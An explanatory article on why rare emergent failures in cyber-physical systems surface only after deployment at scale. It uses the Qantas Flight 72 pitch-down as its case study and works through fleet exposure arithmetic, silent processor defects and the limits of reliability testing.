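# Why rare emergent failures in cyber-physical systems surface only after deployment at scale

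## What is a rare emergent failure?

A cyber-physical system is a machine whose software senses the physical world and acts on it. Examples include cars with automatic braking, airliners with electronic flight controls, infusion pumps and warehouse robots. Each copy of a system is a unit, and all the units of one design in use, whoever owns them, make up a fleet. A unit's operator is the person or organisation that drives, uses, supervises or maintains it. Manufacturers test these systems at length before release, yet some failures appear only after years of service, when thousands of units have run for millions of hours. Such a failure is rare because most units never show it, and emergent because it results from the interaction of parts, operators and surroundings, so examining each alone does not reveal it.

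### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, pitched nose down at 37,000 feet without any command from its pilots. The movement threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, including 12 people who were seriously hurt. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. The main record of the flight is *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

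The aircraft carried three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs), which send airspeed, altitude, attitude and similar data to the flight-control computers. They also send the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls, so the computers push the nose down when they receive a high value. Two minutes before the first pitch-down, ADIRU 1 began to mix brief false values, or spikes, into otherwise correct air data and marked the spikes as valid. Its processor had probably labeled the number for one quantity as another. Some spikes gave the angle of attack as 50.6 degrees when it was actually about 2.3.

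Airbus had built a filter against bad data of this general kind. For most quantities the computers used the median of the three ADIRU values, which a single bad box cannot move far. The angle of attack needed something else, because sensor 1 sits on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, the two right-hand sensors can be wrong together and outvote the correct one. The computers therefore used the average of angles 1 and 2, and protected that average as follows:

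1. Every 40 milliseconds the computer compared all three angles with their median. If one stayed too far off for more than 1 second, the computer ignored that ADIRU's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. As soon as angle 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median, the computer set the current readings aside and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computer took one fresh average of angles 1 and 2. It did not check this sample against the third angle, and it set no limit on how far the value could jump. After that sample it went back to normal operation, in which a limit on the rate of change applied.

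A single short spike did no harm, since it was over before step 3, and the 1-second rule caught a long one. But if one short spike started the 1.2-second hold and another was present when the hold ended, the computer accepted the second spike as real. On Flight 72 it averaged 50.6 and 2.3 degrees to get about 26. The rate limit then made things worse by slowing the return to the true value after the spike ended. Two separate protections responded to the high angle, one with 4 degrees of nose-down elevator and the other with 6. For about 1.8 seconds the captain's sidestick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

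The evidence for this sequence is good. Airbus fed these values into its engineering simulator and reproduced the elevator movement that the flight recorder had captured. The fault messages from the flight also matched the designed logic of the computers. Reproducing the second pitch-down required a more complicated pattern of at least four spikes.

### Fault, trigger and failure

A fault is a flaw in the design, the software or a component, and it may have no effect for years. A trigger is the combination of inputs and conditions that turns the fault into a failure. A failure is an event in which the system does not do what safety or its purpose requires.

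Flight 72 involved two faults. One was the gap in the filter, which two spikes 1.2 seconds apart triggered. For the full 10 degrees of elevator, the aircraft also had to be flying fast with its flaps and landing gear retracted. The other fault was inside the ADIRU, probably a marginal hardware weakness in its processor module. Nobody has identified what triggered it. The ATSB judged software bugs, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference all unlikely, and had too little evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip.

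Usage of these words varies. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of research on resilience in cyber-physical systems, uses "fault" for any deviation in a signal, "error" for the resulting deviation in the system's estimate of its state, and "failure" for the point where the error breaks a safety limit. In those terms, the spike was the fault and the figure of 26 degrees was the error, but there is no word for the gap in the filter during the years when nothing happened. The older engineering sense of "fault" is more useful for explaining late failures because it covers that gap.

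### What made it emergent

The service record shows that neither fault was enough by itself. In September 2006, the same ADIRU in the same aircraft sent spikes for half an hour with no reported effect on the flight path, because none happened to fall at the critical spacing. The Airbus A320 also flew with this model of ADIRU, but its filter had no 1.2-second hold, so the spikes would not have significantly affected it. The A330 and A340 flew more than 28 million hours with the gap in their shared filter, and only this one flight pitched down because of it.

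Each part also met its own specification. Airbus allowed the ADIRU an undetected failure rate of 3 in 100,000 flight hours, and the manufacturer's analysis estimated the actual rate at about a quarter of that. Bulusu gives a comparable example from control engineering, where a controller may be provably stable at the sampling rate its designers assumed but lose that guarantee when an operating system task overruns and silently adds delay. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the same mechanism in AI-driven robots and vehicles, where an early error alters the inputs to every later stage.

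Emergent failures can be foreseeable, though. Airbus created the gap while fixing a weakness in the earlier filter, which came from the A320 and could reject the one correct sensor, as a test flight in December 1991 had shown. The redesign added the 1.2-second hold. Airbus's safety assessment of the new version listed the eventual outcome, a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract, and rated it hazardous. But the assessment contained only one route to that outcome, in which two ADIRUs gave wrong angles at once, and Airbus calculated the probability of that failure at less than one in a billion per flight hour.

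The ATSB thought that a systematic check of the filter against all types of input, in each of its modes and especially at the transitions between them, could probably have found the gap. The investigators could not establish whether anyone at Airbus attempted such a check in 1991 or 1992, but they did establish why nobody looked for this pattern in particular. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but in its experience a single flight had very few. The ADIRU's manufacturer had supplied a list of the ways the unit could fail, and frequent spikes were not on it. An engineer who examined the filter alone might have found the gap without having any reason to think it mattered.

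### How rare it was

Exposure is the total operation of a fleet, summed over all its units, in hours, miles or uses. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. By April 2010 ADIRUs of this model had run for over 128 million hours, and the ATSB knew of three occasions on which one had produced the spikes:

3 ÷ 128,000,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per unit hour

That is about 2 occurrences per 100 million hours. One box running continuously would show the problem about once every 4,900 years on average.

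The pitch-down happened once in 28 million flight hours, or about 3.6 times per 100 million. This rate looks higher than that of the spikes that caused it only because the spikes are counted per unit hour. An A330 carries three ADIRUs, so every flight hour adds three unit hours, and the spikes occurred roughly 7 times per 100 million flight hours. European certification guidance of the time required a hazardous outcome to be no more likely than "extremely remote", a band that ran from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion flight hours. The A330 was within that band, so its flight-control system met the numerical safety target even though the pitch-down injured 119 people.

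These rates call for caution for reasons beyond the small counts. Two of the three spike events came from a single box, serial number 4167. If all of the more than 8,000 boxes in service had been equally prone, the chance of two of the three events occurring in the same box would have been about 1 in 2,700. It is far more likely that a few boxes were susceptible and the rest hardly at all, as the ATSB also concluded. The figure of 2 in 100 million is therefore an average over a mixed population, and it may not describe any individual box well.

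How often a design fault causes a failure also depends on conditions in service. An operational profile describes how often each kind of input or situation occurs in use. The filter's normal profile contained few spikes, and two spikes 1.2 seconds apart would almost never occur. After ADIRU 1 malfunctioned, the profile changed. Spikes arrived in large numbers, and the gap let some through within two minutes, although the filter's code had not changed.

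### Occurring, being noticed and being traced

Saying that a failure "surfaced" in 2008 combines three separate steps: the failure occurred, someone noticed it, and someone traced it to a fault that other units may share. The three known spike events reached different steps.

| Date | ADIRU | When the crew switched off its air data | Effect on flight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2006 | 4167 | After 30 minutes | None reported |
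| 7 October 2008 | 4167 | Not before the pitch-downs | Two pitch-downs |
| 27 December 2008 | 4122, in another Qantas A330 | After 28 seconds | None |

The crew noticed the failure in 2006 because they were getting false stall warnings. They discussed it with maintenance staff by radio, turned the ADIRU off and recorded the problem in the technical log. Engineers later realigned the unit and tested it, and it passed. The spikes always stopped when the power was switched off and on again, so a ground test could not detect them. Nobody traced the event to a wider fault, and two years later the same unit failed again in the same aircraft.

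Ordinary record-keeping made tracing harder. Following general industry practice, Qantas logged a unit's serial number only when engineers removed the unit for examination. The manufacturer learned only about units that were returned to it. Its main reliability figure, the mean time between failures, counted only returned units with a confirmed defect, so it excluded any unit that malfunctioned in flight but passed its test on the ground. Across the A330 and A340 fleets, the mean time between failures rose from about 11,500 hours in 2004 to 19,600 in 2008, so by this measure the ADIRU was becoming steadily more reliable during the period when the spikes first appeared.

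The same practice means that three is best read as a minimum. The ATSB searched Qantas's own records from 2003 to 2008 and found 116 other events with ADIRU fault messages, none of which matched the pattern of the three. The search also shows why engineers in 2006 would have had trouble recognizing the problem. Equipment faults on modern aircraft are common, redundant units normally compensate for them, and one odd event among more than a hundred does not stand out. The ATSB accepted that there were good reasons not to investigate further in 2006, and thought that recording serial numbers would not have prevented the accident.

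Tracing the failure was useful long before anyone could fully explain it. Eight days after the accident, Airbus instructed A330 crews to switch off the affected ADIRU's data if a particular fault message appeared. The crew in the December 2008 incident followed that procedure within half a minute, which ruled out a pitch-down. Airbus later redesigned the filter.

### Why such failures come late

The hardware weakness probably existed in a small number of boxes, whose components came from the same or adjacent production batches. But every unit with the same software version runs an identical copy, so a software design fault is present throughout the fleet from the first day. Each A330 carried several copies of the fault. After the first pitch-down on Flight 72, the aircraft's self-checks removed the leading computer from that role. By the second pitch-down, another computer had taken over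 the role, running the same filter with the same gap.

Wear doesn't explain the delay either. Engineers can estimate how often a capacitor or a memory chip will fail from handbooks and service experience, and the ADIRU's safety analysis included such an estimate for each component. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 1988 guidance offered no such method for software, because it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" that remain after testing.

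The filter therefore had the same gap in 1992, when the first of these aircraft entered service, as it did sixteen years later. The delay must have come from how the fleet was used, and there are three main possible explanations. The first is more exposure: as flight hours accumulate, even a very improbable trigger becomes likely to occur somewhere. The second is more varied use, since new operators, places and habits can give a system inputs that its designers and early users never did. The third is interaction between units, which can share a road, a network or a software update and fail together from one cause. Flight 72 is mostly a case of more exposure. Neither turbulence nor the pilots' inputs helped start the pitch-downs, and the investigators found nothing in the way Qantas equipped, flew or maintained its aircraft that would explain the spikes.

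## Why does a rare failure become likely in a large fleet?

Chance alone can delay a rare failure for as long as the A330's, even if the system, its operators and its surroundings never change, because a fleet accumulates exposure far faster than a test program does.

### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose a system has a small probability p of failing each time it handles an input. It then has a probability of 1 − p of handling that input correctly. If the inputs are independent of each other, it has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of handling n of them in a row correctly. In every other case it fails at least once, so:

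P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Butler and Finelli derive this formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for programs such as flight-control software, which run the same code many times a second. They give software a probability of failing because its inputs arrive at random, even though the code is fixed and its answer to a given input is either right or wrong. The value of p therefore depends on how often the inputs include one that triggers the failure.

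Engineers usually count hours instead of inputs. A system that handles K inputs an hour has a failure rate λ of K × p, and in T hours of exposure it handles K × T inputs. When p is tiny and the number of inputs is huge, the formula is almost exactly equal to:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − e^(−λT)

Here e is the constant of about 2.718, and λT is the expected number of failures. When λT is well below 1, it is also roughly the chance of seeing at least one failure. At larger values, λT exceeds that chance, because the expected number can grow without limit while the chance levels off at 100%.

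Take a design with a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one failure in ten million hours. At ten inputs a second, a typical minimum for digital flight control according to Butler and Finelli, it would fail on about one input in 360 billion. The manufacturer tests it for 100,000 hours before release:

λT = 10⁻⁷ × 100,000 = 0.01, so P = 1 − e^(−0.01) ≈ 1%

Ninety-nine such test programs in a hundred would end without a failure. The manufacturer then sells 10,000 units, and each runs for 3,000 hours a year, which makes 30 million hours in total:

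λT = 10⁻⁷ × 30,000,000 = 3, so P = 1 − e^(−3) ≈ 95%

This fleet will have three failures a year on average, with the first after an average of four months. The design is as reliable as it was during testing, but the fleet now accumulates the test program's 100,000 hours of operation every 29 hours. Testers would have needed the same 30 million hours to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

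| Units in the fleet | Hours per year | Expected failures per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Average wait for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.0003 | 0.03% | 3,300 years |
| 100 | 300,000 | 0.03 | 3% | 33 years |
| 1,000 | 3 million | 0.3 | 26% | 3 years 4 months |
| 10,000 | 30 million | 3 | 95% | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 300 million | 30 | Over 99.9% | 12 days |

Real fleets take time to reach full size. If this one grew steadily from nothing to 10,000 units over five years, it would average 1,000 units in its first year and have a 26% chance of a failure that year.

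The calculation assumes that λ is constant and that failures are independent. A constant λ is the same in every hour, whatever the unit's age, location or operator. Butler and Finelli note that a changing rate makes the problem harder, because testers then have to estimate it separately for each point in a mission. Independence means that a failure in one unit doesn't change the chance that another will fail. The 95% figure depends on independence, although the average of three failures a year does not. If a single cause disabled 30 units at once, and this happened once in ten years on average, the fleet would still average three failures a year but would have only about a 10% chance of seeing any in a given year.

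### One unit and the whole fleet

Each unit in the example runs for 3,000 hours a year, so its chance of failing in a year is 3,000 × 10⁻⁷, or 3 in 10,000. In an average year, 9,997 of the 10,000 units don't have the failure. A person who used one unit for 20 years would have about a 0.6% chance of seeing it.

Nearly every operator who reports no trouble is telling the truth, but the report is almost no evidence about whether the fault exists. A single unit has a 99.97% chance of a year without failure if the fault exists and a 100% chance if it doesn't. Even an operator running 100 units for ten years would have about a three in four chance of seeing no failures if the fault exists.

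The decision determines whether the individual failure rate or the fleet total matters. A patient connected to an infusion pump cares about the chance that this pump will fail, however many others exist. The manufacturer and the regulator are responsible for every failure, so they also need the total.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* gives the agency's engineers formulas for both fleet risk and individual risk, for assessing a safety problem in airliners already in service. The current draft was released in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), a notice from an association of aircraft parts makers. Fleet risk is the rate of the faulty condition multiplied by each aircraft's average daily use, the number of days, the number of aircraft, the chance that the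 condition leads to an accident, and the number of deaths expected in that accident. Individual risk is the chance of death per flight hour, so its formula leaves out daily use, days and number of aircraft.

The FAA considers both fleet risk and the risk to each passenger when deciding whether a condition is a safety issue. Fleet risk also affects the timetable for a repair. For aircraft carrying 150 people or more, the analyst calculates how many days the uncorrected fleet can fly before the expected number of deaths reaches three. A fleet twice as large would reach that number in half the time, although each passenger's risk per hour would be the same.

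The total number of failures in a fleet is a poor way to compare designs. A car with half the failure rate of its rival and ten times the sales will have five times as many failures, but it is still the safer car to drive. The total is more useful for deciding whether to fix a fault, particularly one in software. If a repair means fitting a new part to every unit, its cost grows with the number of failures it prevents, so fleet size has little effect on whether the repair is worthwhile. A software correction costs about the same to write for 100 units as for 10,000, so the case for it gets stronger as the fleet grows.

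### A fault in every unit or a defect in a few

An average rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour could describe two very different fleets. In one, all 10,000 units contain the same software fault and each fails at that rate. In the other, 10 units have a manufacturing defect that makes them fail at 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the remaining 9,990 never fail in this way. The second fleet also expects three failures a year:

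10 units × 3,000 hours × 10⁻⁴ = 3

The chance of at least one failure in the year is again 95%, so the fleet formula cannot distinguish the two cases, even though the individual risks are very different. Each defective unit has a 26% chance of failing within a year and the others have none, so the average of 3 in 10,000 does not describe any unit. The FAA's draft deals with this by letting analysts divide a fleet into sub-fleets, calculate each one's risk separately and add the results. It also lets them base individual risk on flights that are more dangerous than average.

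Testing also works differently for a shared software fault than for a defect in a few units. Suppose the manufacturer's 100,000 test hours came from 33 units running for about 3,000 hours each. With a shared fault, any of these units could show the failure, and running them longer would eventually reveal it. With a defect in one unit per thousand, there is only about a 3% chance that the 33 include a defective one. Running the same units longer can't raise the chance of discovery above that, so the manufacturer would have to test more units. A short test of every unit before delivery could remove some of the defective ones, but it can't sort good units from bad when all of them have the same fault.

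A second failure helps show whether all units are equally prone to fail or only a few are defective. In a fleet of 10,000 where the first unit to fail goes back into service, the chance that the same unit fails next is 1 in 10,000 if all units are equally prone, and 1 in 10 if only ten are defective. The ATSB used similar reasoning to reach its conclusion about the A330's data units.

### Processors that miscalculate silently

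The best figures on defects in a small share of units come from data centers. Data centers are not cyber-physical systems, but each large operator owns a huge number of processors and can check their work. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes processor cores (the individual computing units on a chip) in Google's servers that sometimes gave wrong answers without crashing or raising an error. Google found a few such cores per several thousand machines but did not publish an exact rate. Meta reported in the same year that it had detected hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. One of these processors occasionally miscalculated a file's size as zero, which caused a database to lose files.

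In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023), Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran 633 test programs on more than a million processors at Alibaba Cloud over 32 months and found that 3.61 in every 10,000 were faulty. The chip manufacturer confirmed all of them.

Later estimates are higher. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of silently faulty chips at Google at about one in 1,000. Meta (2025) reported about the same rate for its devices. Better testing may explain some of the increase, so the figures do not prove that chips have become worse. At this rate, a business with ten processors has about a 1% chance of owning a faulty one. If it did, its engineers would probably look for a bug in their own software, since programmers normally assume that the hardware calculates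 correctly.

A fleet's failure rate depends on how often each faulty chip goes wrong, as well as on how many chips are faulty. Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Veritas* that no public data showed how often programs in large fleets went wrong. Mitra and colleagues supply part of the answer. On two of Google's computing platforms, the median processor known to be faulty gave 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,200 hours. Ten such processors would together produce a wrong output about every five days. Google had already caught these chips, so the sample may lean towards those that go wrong often. The rate was similar, at 916,000 per billion hours, when Google placed checks inside real AI training jobs running on defective accelerator chips.

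A three-day test would have about a 6% chance of catching a processor that makes one error every 1,200 hours. Google's actual results were not much better. On one widely used server platform, a few days of testing before deployment found 12% of the machines that turned out to have defective chips, including chips that caused crashes. Tests during service found another 29%, investigations of suspicious events in machine logs found 49%, and checks built into important software services found the last 10%.

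At Alibaba, by contrast, 90% of the faulty processors identified had failed a test before they entered service. Part of the gap comes from how the faults were counted. Wang and colleagues counted only processors that failed a test program, so their total omits defects that none of the programs could reveal, and they knew of such defects. Google's total includes machines that it found by other means. If we count only the machines that Google found by testing, the share caught before deployment rises from 12% to about 30%, which still leaves most of the difference unexplained. Alibaba tested its processors at three points before deployment, which may have helped.

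Defects like these also cast doubt on the assumption of a constant failure rate. *Cores that don't count* warns that a small change in a program's code can greatly change how reliably a faulty core runs it. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 graphics processors that had silently corrupted AI training at ByteDance. Some defective devices passed general stress tests and failed only on particular training data, and faults often developed later through aging. The usual synthetic tests missed more than 60% of defective devices, so ByteDance built a tool that reruns the exact job that went wrong on the same data.

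The rates may not apply to aircraft or medical equipment. Mitra and colleagues note that safety-critical systems often perform the same computation on two or three sets of hardware and compare the results, which uses too much energy, time and chip area for ordinary servers. This can expose a single bad processor but is less helpful against a fault that every copy contains.

### From failure to recognition

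A company that owns every machine in its fleet can look for patterns directly. Bronson describes in *Core dump epidemiology* how OpenAI fixed an 18-year-old software bug by analyzing crashes across its data infrastructure as a population. Owners can also search for faults before anyone complains. Meta (2022) found that short tests running alongside normal work detect 70% of its data-corruption faults within 15 days, whereas tests during machine downtime may take about six months. Only the downtime tests detect the remaining 30%, so Meta uses both.

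Most cars and medical devices have thousands of separate operators, and the manufacturer learns of many failures only if someone reports them. Suppose that operators report one failure in five and that nobody suspects a common fault until three reports have arrived. Both numbers are assumptions for the sake of illustration. The fleet of 10,000 units has three failures a year, which produce 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 reports a year, so the average wait for the third report is:

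3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 years

The first failure occurs after four months on average, and the reporting system adds another four years and eight months of delay. In the first year, there is a 95% chance of a failure but only about a 2% chance that the manufacturer receives three reports. After ten years, there is still a 6% chance that it has received fewer than three.

In general, if operators report a fraction q of failures and recognition takes k reports, the average delay is k ÷ (q × λ × annual exposure). The average number of failures before recognition is k ÷ q, which is 15 in the example. Fleet size does not affect this number. A fleet ten times larger would reach the third report in six months instead of five years, but still after about 15 failures. Better reporting reduces the harm. If operators reported every failure, the pattern would be visible after three, which this fleet would reach in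 a year.

Investigators may also dismiss a valid report because they cannot reproduce the failure. The A330 data unit that malfunctioned in 2006 passed its ground test. Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to their makers for analysis, and the makers could not reproduce the problem in 36% of those. These chips are not a random sample, because Google picks the ones that look most informative, and in some cases the chip was sound and the fault was in another part of the machine. But if investigators dismissed the same share of valid reports in the example, the average wait for recognition would rise from five years to nearly eight.

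The manufacturer is less likely to notice a defect when only a few units have it and operators scrap each one after its first failure. The ten defective units in the earlier example would then cause at most ten failures. If one failure in five is reported, the manufacturer could expect only two reports, and the chance of ever receiving three is about one in three. More often than not, all the defective units would leave the fleet without anyone seeing a pattern, and the manufacturer could go on producing more of them.

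## How much testing would it take to find a rare failure first?

To find a rare failure before its customers do, a manufacturer needs roughly as much exposure in testing as the fleet will have accumulated when the failure appears. No test program could provide that much exposure for the most demanding systems.

### One failure in ten billion hours

Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing life-critical software, such as aircraft flight control, would need. The usual requirement for such systems was a probability of failure between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of 1 to 10 hours. They took the strictest combination, a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. With a constant failure rate, that means 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour, or a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours.

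They then considered a life test. The tester runs n copies of the system under real operating conditions, replaces any that fail, and stops after r failures. If the mean time to failure is μ, the expected duration is:

D = μ × r ÷ n

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fault-tolerant systems are so expensive, they added, that a test rarely includes more than ten copies.

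A test that stops at the first failure is also poor evidence. Suppose a tester wants to distinguish a system that meets the requirement from one that fails ten times as often, and is willing to reject 5% of good systems by mistake. If the test stops at the first failure, the tester would accept about 60% of the bad systems. Waiting for three failures cuts this to about 1%, but even 10,000 copies of a good system running at once would take an average of 342 years to produce three failures in total.

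### A long test and a large fleet

Running 10,000 copies for one year produces the same exposure as running one copy for 10,000 years. To test at that scale, the manufacturer would have to pay to operate an entire fleet. Customers pay to operate the copies they use, so operating hours accumulate much faster after deployment than during testing.

The two exposures determine which failures are likely to surface late. In the earlier example, the manufacturer tests for 100,000 hours and then sells 10,000 units, which run for 600 million hours over 20 years. The test has at least a 95% chance of showing any failure with a rate above 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. For the fleet, that threshold is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is 6,000 times lower. The fleet will almost certainly have any failure whose rate lies between the two thresholds, but the test may miss it. Doubling the testing would only reduce the factor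 to 3,000.

Testing many copies briefly is equivalent to testing a few for longer only when the failure rate is constant over time and the same for every copy. A fault that takes months of continuous running to cause a failure will not appear in 10,000 copies that each run for a day.

### The rule of three

Most tests of a well-made system end without a failure, so engineers need to know how much a clean result proves. If the failure rate is λ or worse, the chance of running for T hours without a failure is at most e^(−λT). A tester who wants to be confident, to a level C, that such a bad system would have failed sets this chance equal to 1 − C:

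e^(−λT) = 1 − C, so T = −ln(1 − C) ÷ λ

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the test must run without failure for about three times the mean time to failure (1 ÷ λ) that the manufacturer wants to claim. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Confidence | Failure-free test, as a multiple of the target mean time to failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 |
| 90% | 2.3 |
| 95% | 3.0 |
| 99% | 4.6 |

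Confidence here is a property of the test. At 95% confidence, if a system exactly at the limit were tested 100 times, about 95 of those tests would each include at least one failure. The chance that a system that passes is good also depends on how likely it was to be good beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

A system that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of passing, while one that is ten times better has a 74% chance. So to be reasonably sure of proving a claim, a manufacturer has to build a system much better than the claim. If one failure occurs, the test length needed for 95% confidence grows from 3 to 4.7 times the target, provided nobody changes the system in the meantime.

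### Reactor protection and continuous control

How feasible such a test is depends on how often the system has to act. A reactor protection system acts only when a dangerous condition arises, so engineers state its reliability as a probability of failure per demand. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000), a tester must see about 4,600 demands without a failure to claim with 99% confidence that the system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. To claim at most one failure in 10,000, the tester must see about 46,000.

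Engineers ran a test of 46,000 demands on the primary protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. This system contains about 100,000 lines of software. However, they did the statistical testing only after the regulator had licensed the system. The tests before licensing were intensive, but they did not represent the mix of demands that would arise in service, so they could not support a direct reliability figure. The experts who weighed all the evidence agreed that it did not justify the original requirement of one failure in 10,000 demands. They accepted one in 1,000, which proved sufficient after a second look at the safety case for the whole plant. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.)

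For a system that runs continuously, a claim of 10,000 hours between failures (a little over a year) requires about 46,000 failure-free hours at the same confidence, and a claim of 100,000 hours requires about 460,000.

Testers can present demands to a protection system much faster than a reactor would. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program receiving one input a day in service and ten a second in testing would take an average of 1.3 years of testing to fail once, even at their one-in-a-billion requirement. Flight-control software handles at least ten inputs a second in service, so testers can't speed up its tests much.

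Littlewood also reports a result that he and Lorenzo Strigini published in 1993. If all we know about a system is that it has run for t hours without failure, we can claim only an even chance that it will run for another t hours. One way to derive this is to treat every possible failure rate as equally plausible at the start and then update on the clean record. The chance of a further s hours without failure is then:

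t ÷ (t + s)

This equals one half when s = t. The manufacturer in the earlier example has 100,000 clean test hours and a fleet that will run for 30 million hours in a year. On the test record alone, the chance of a year without failures is 100,000 ÷ 30,100,000, or about 0.3%. The formula also agrees with Butler and Finelli. Reducing the chance of failure in the next 10 hours to one in a billion requires a clean record of about 10¹⁰ hours.

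### Test-driving autonomous cars

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the failure-free formula to cars that drive themselves, counting miles instead of hours. If R is the probability of completing one mile without a failure, the distance required is:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

They took the US death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as the limit. At 95% confidence:

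n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive about 275 million miles without a death.

Their study also estimates that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. After x deaths, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 ÷ √x, as a fraction of the estimate. A margin of 20% therefore requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the 2013 rate. Showing only that the cars' death rate is below the 2013 rate would take 275 million miles without a death. Nobody would plan the longer drive as a test before release, because about 96 people would die during it.

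The developer of a car that causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would need to drive it 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that it is safer. If the car caused 5% fewer deaths, the developer would need 215 billion miles.

| Purpose of the test | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
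| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a car 20% better than human drivers is better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Injuries and crashes are common enough to test for, at least when the car is much better than a human driver. But they are only indirect evidence about deaths, because a car could have few minor collisions and still kill more people.

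Derek Jones and Strigini disagreed about the size of the test fleet in an exchange reproduced in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Jones asked why Kalra and Paddock had assumed only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, and he called Kalra and Paddock's figure of 400 years "just silly". Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation at all, and that 100,000 cars on the road would already be mass operation.

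Both calculations are correct. Jones's fleet would cover even the 275 million miles in just over five months, but if the cars were only as safe as human drivers, about three people would die in that time. His argument therefore supports gathering evidence during a rollout, but it doesn't solve the problem of what to know beforehand. Chambers raised a different objection, that any change to the code or to a neural network's parameters invalidates a claim based on past operation.

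### Extrapolating from repairs

Systems change during testing too, because engineers fix the faults they find. An analyst using a reliability growth model tries to make use of these changes by recording how long each successive version ran before it failed, fitting a trend, and extrapolating it to the latest version.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data from an experiment on six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. Their flight-control requirement corresponds to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, engineers would meet that requirement after removing 23 bugs, but at ten inputs a second, the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years to cause a failure. Across the six programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

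Littlewood found similar diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. The system's estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds after about 6,400 seconds of testing, and 1,054 seconds after about 74,000. Nearly 12 times as much testing raised the estimate less than fourfold, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to be found early.

The last repair may also have introduced a new fault. A good record of earlier repairs can't rule this out, and Littlewood considered it the most serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software. He thought the cautious course was to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free operation since the repair. The manufacturer would then have to use the rule of three again.

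### Combining less reliable parts

Engineers can test a modest claim about each of several components, but they can multiply the results into a strong claim about the whole system only if the components fail independently. Suppose that separate teams write several versions of a program, each of which fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that the true rate of joint failures could be once in 10 million hours, and a tester who ran the versions for 100 years would most likely see none. Confirming that the failures are independent would take as many hours as testing the whole system directly.

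Littlewood describes a more plausible version of the argument, for a complex primary system with a very simple backup like the hard-wired one at Sizewell B. Suppose that the primary fails on one demand in 10,000, and that there is a 1% chance that the backup contains any design fault at all. The chance of both failing is then at most:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per demand

This also assumes independence, but between the primary failing and the backup containing a fault. Two complex programs may both fail on the same difficult input, but whether the backup contains a fault doesn't depend on the input. Tests can support the figure for the primary, and the backup may be simple enough that its design can be proved correct. It would be much harder to show a rate of one failure in a million demands by testing the combined system.

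### When enough testing is feasible

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that some software is small enough for testers to measure its reliability directly. To be 99% confident that the software fails on at most one in a million inputs, they need to run 4.61 million tests without a failure. His laboratory, part of the UK Ministry of Defence, built an automated system that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. On a 32-core machine, 4.61 million tests would take less than eight minutes.

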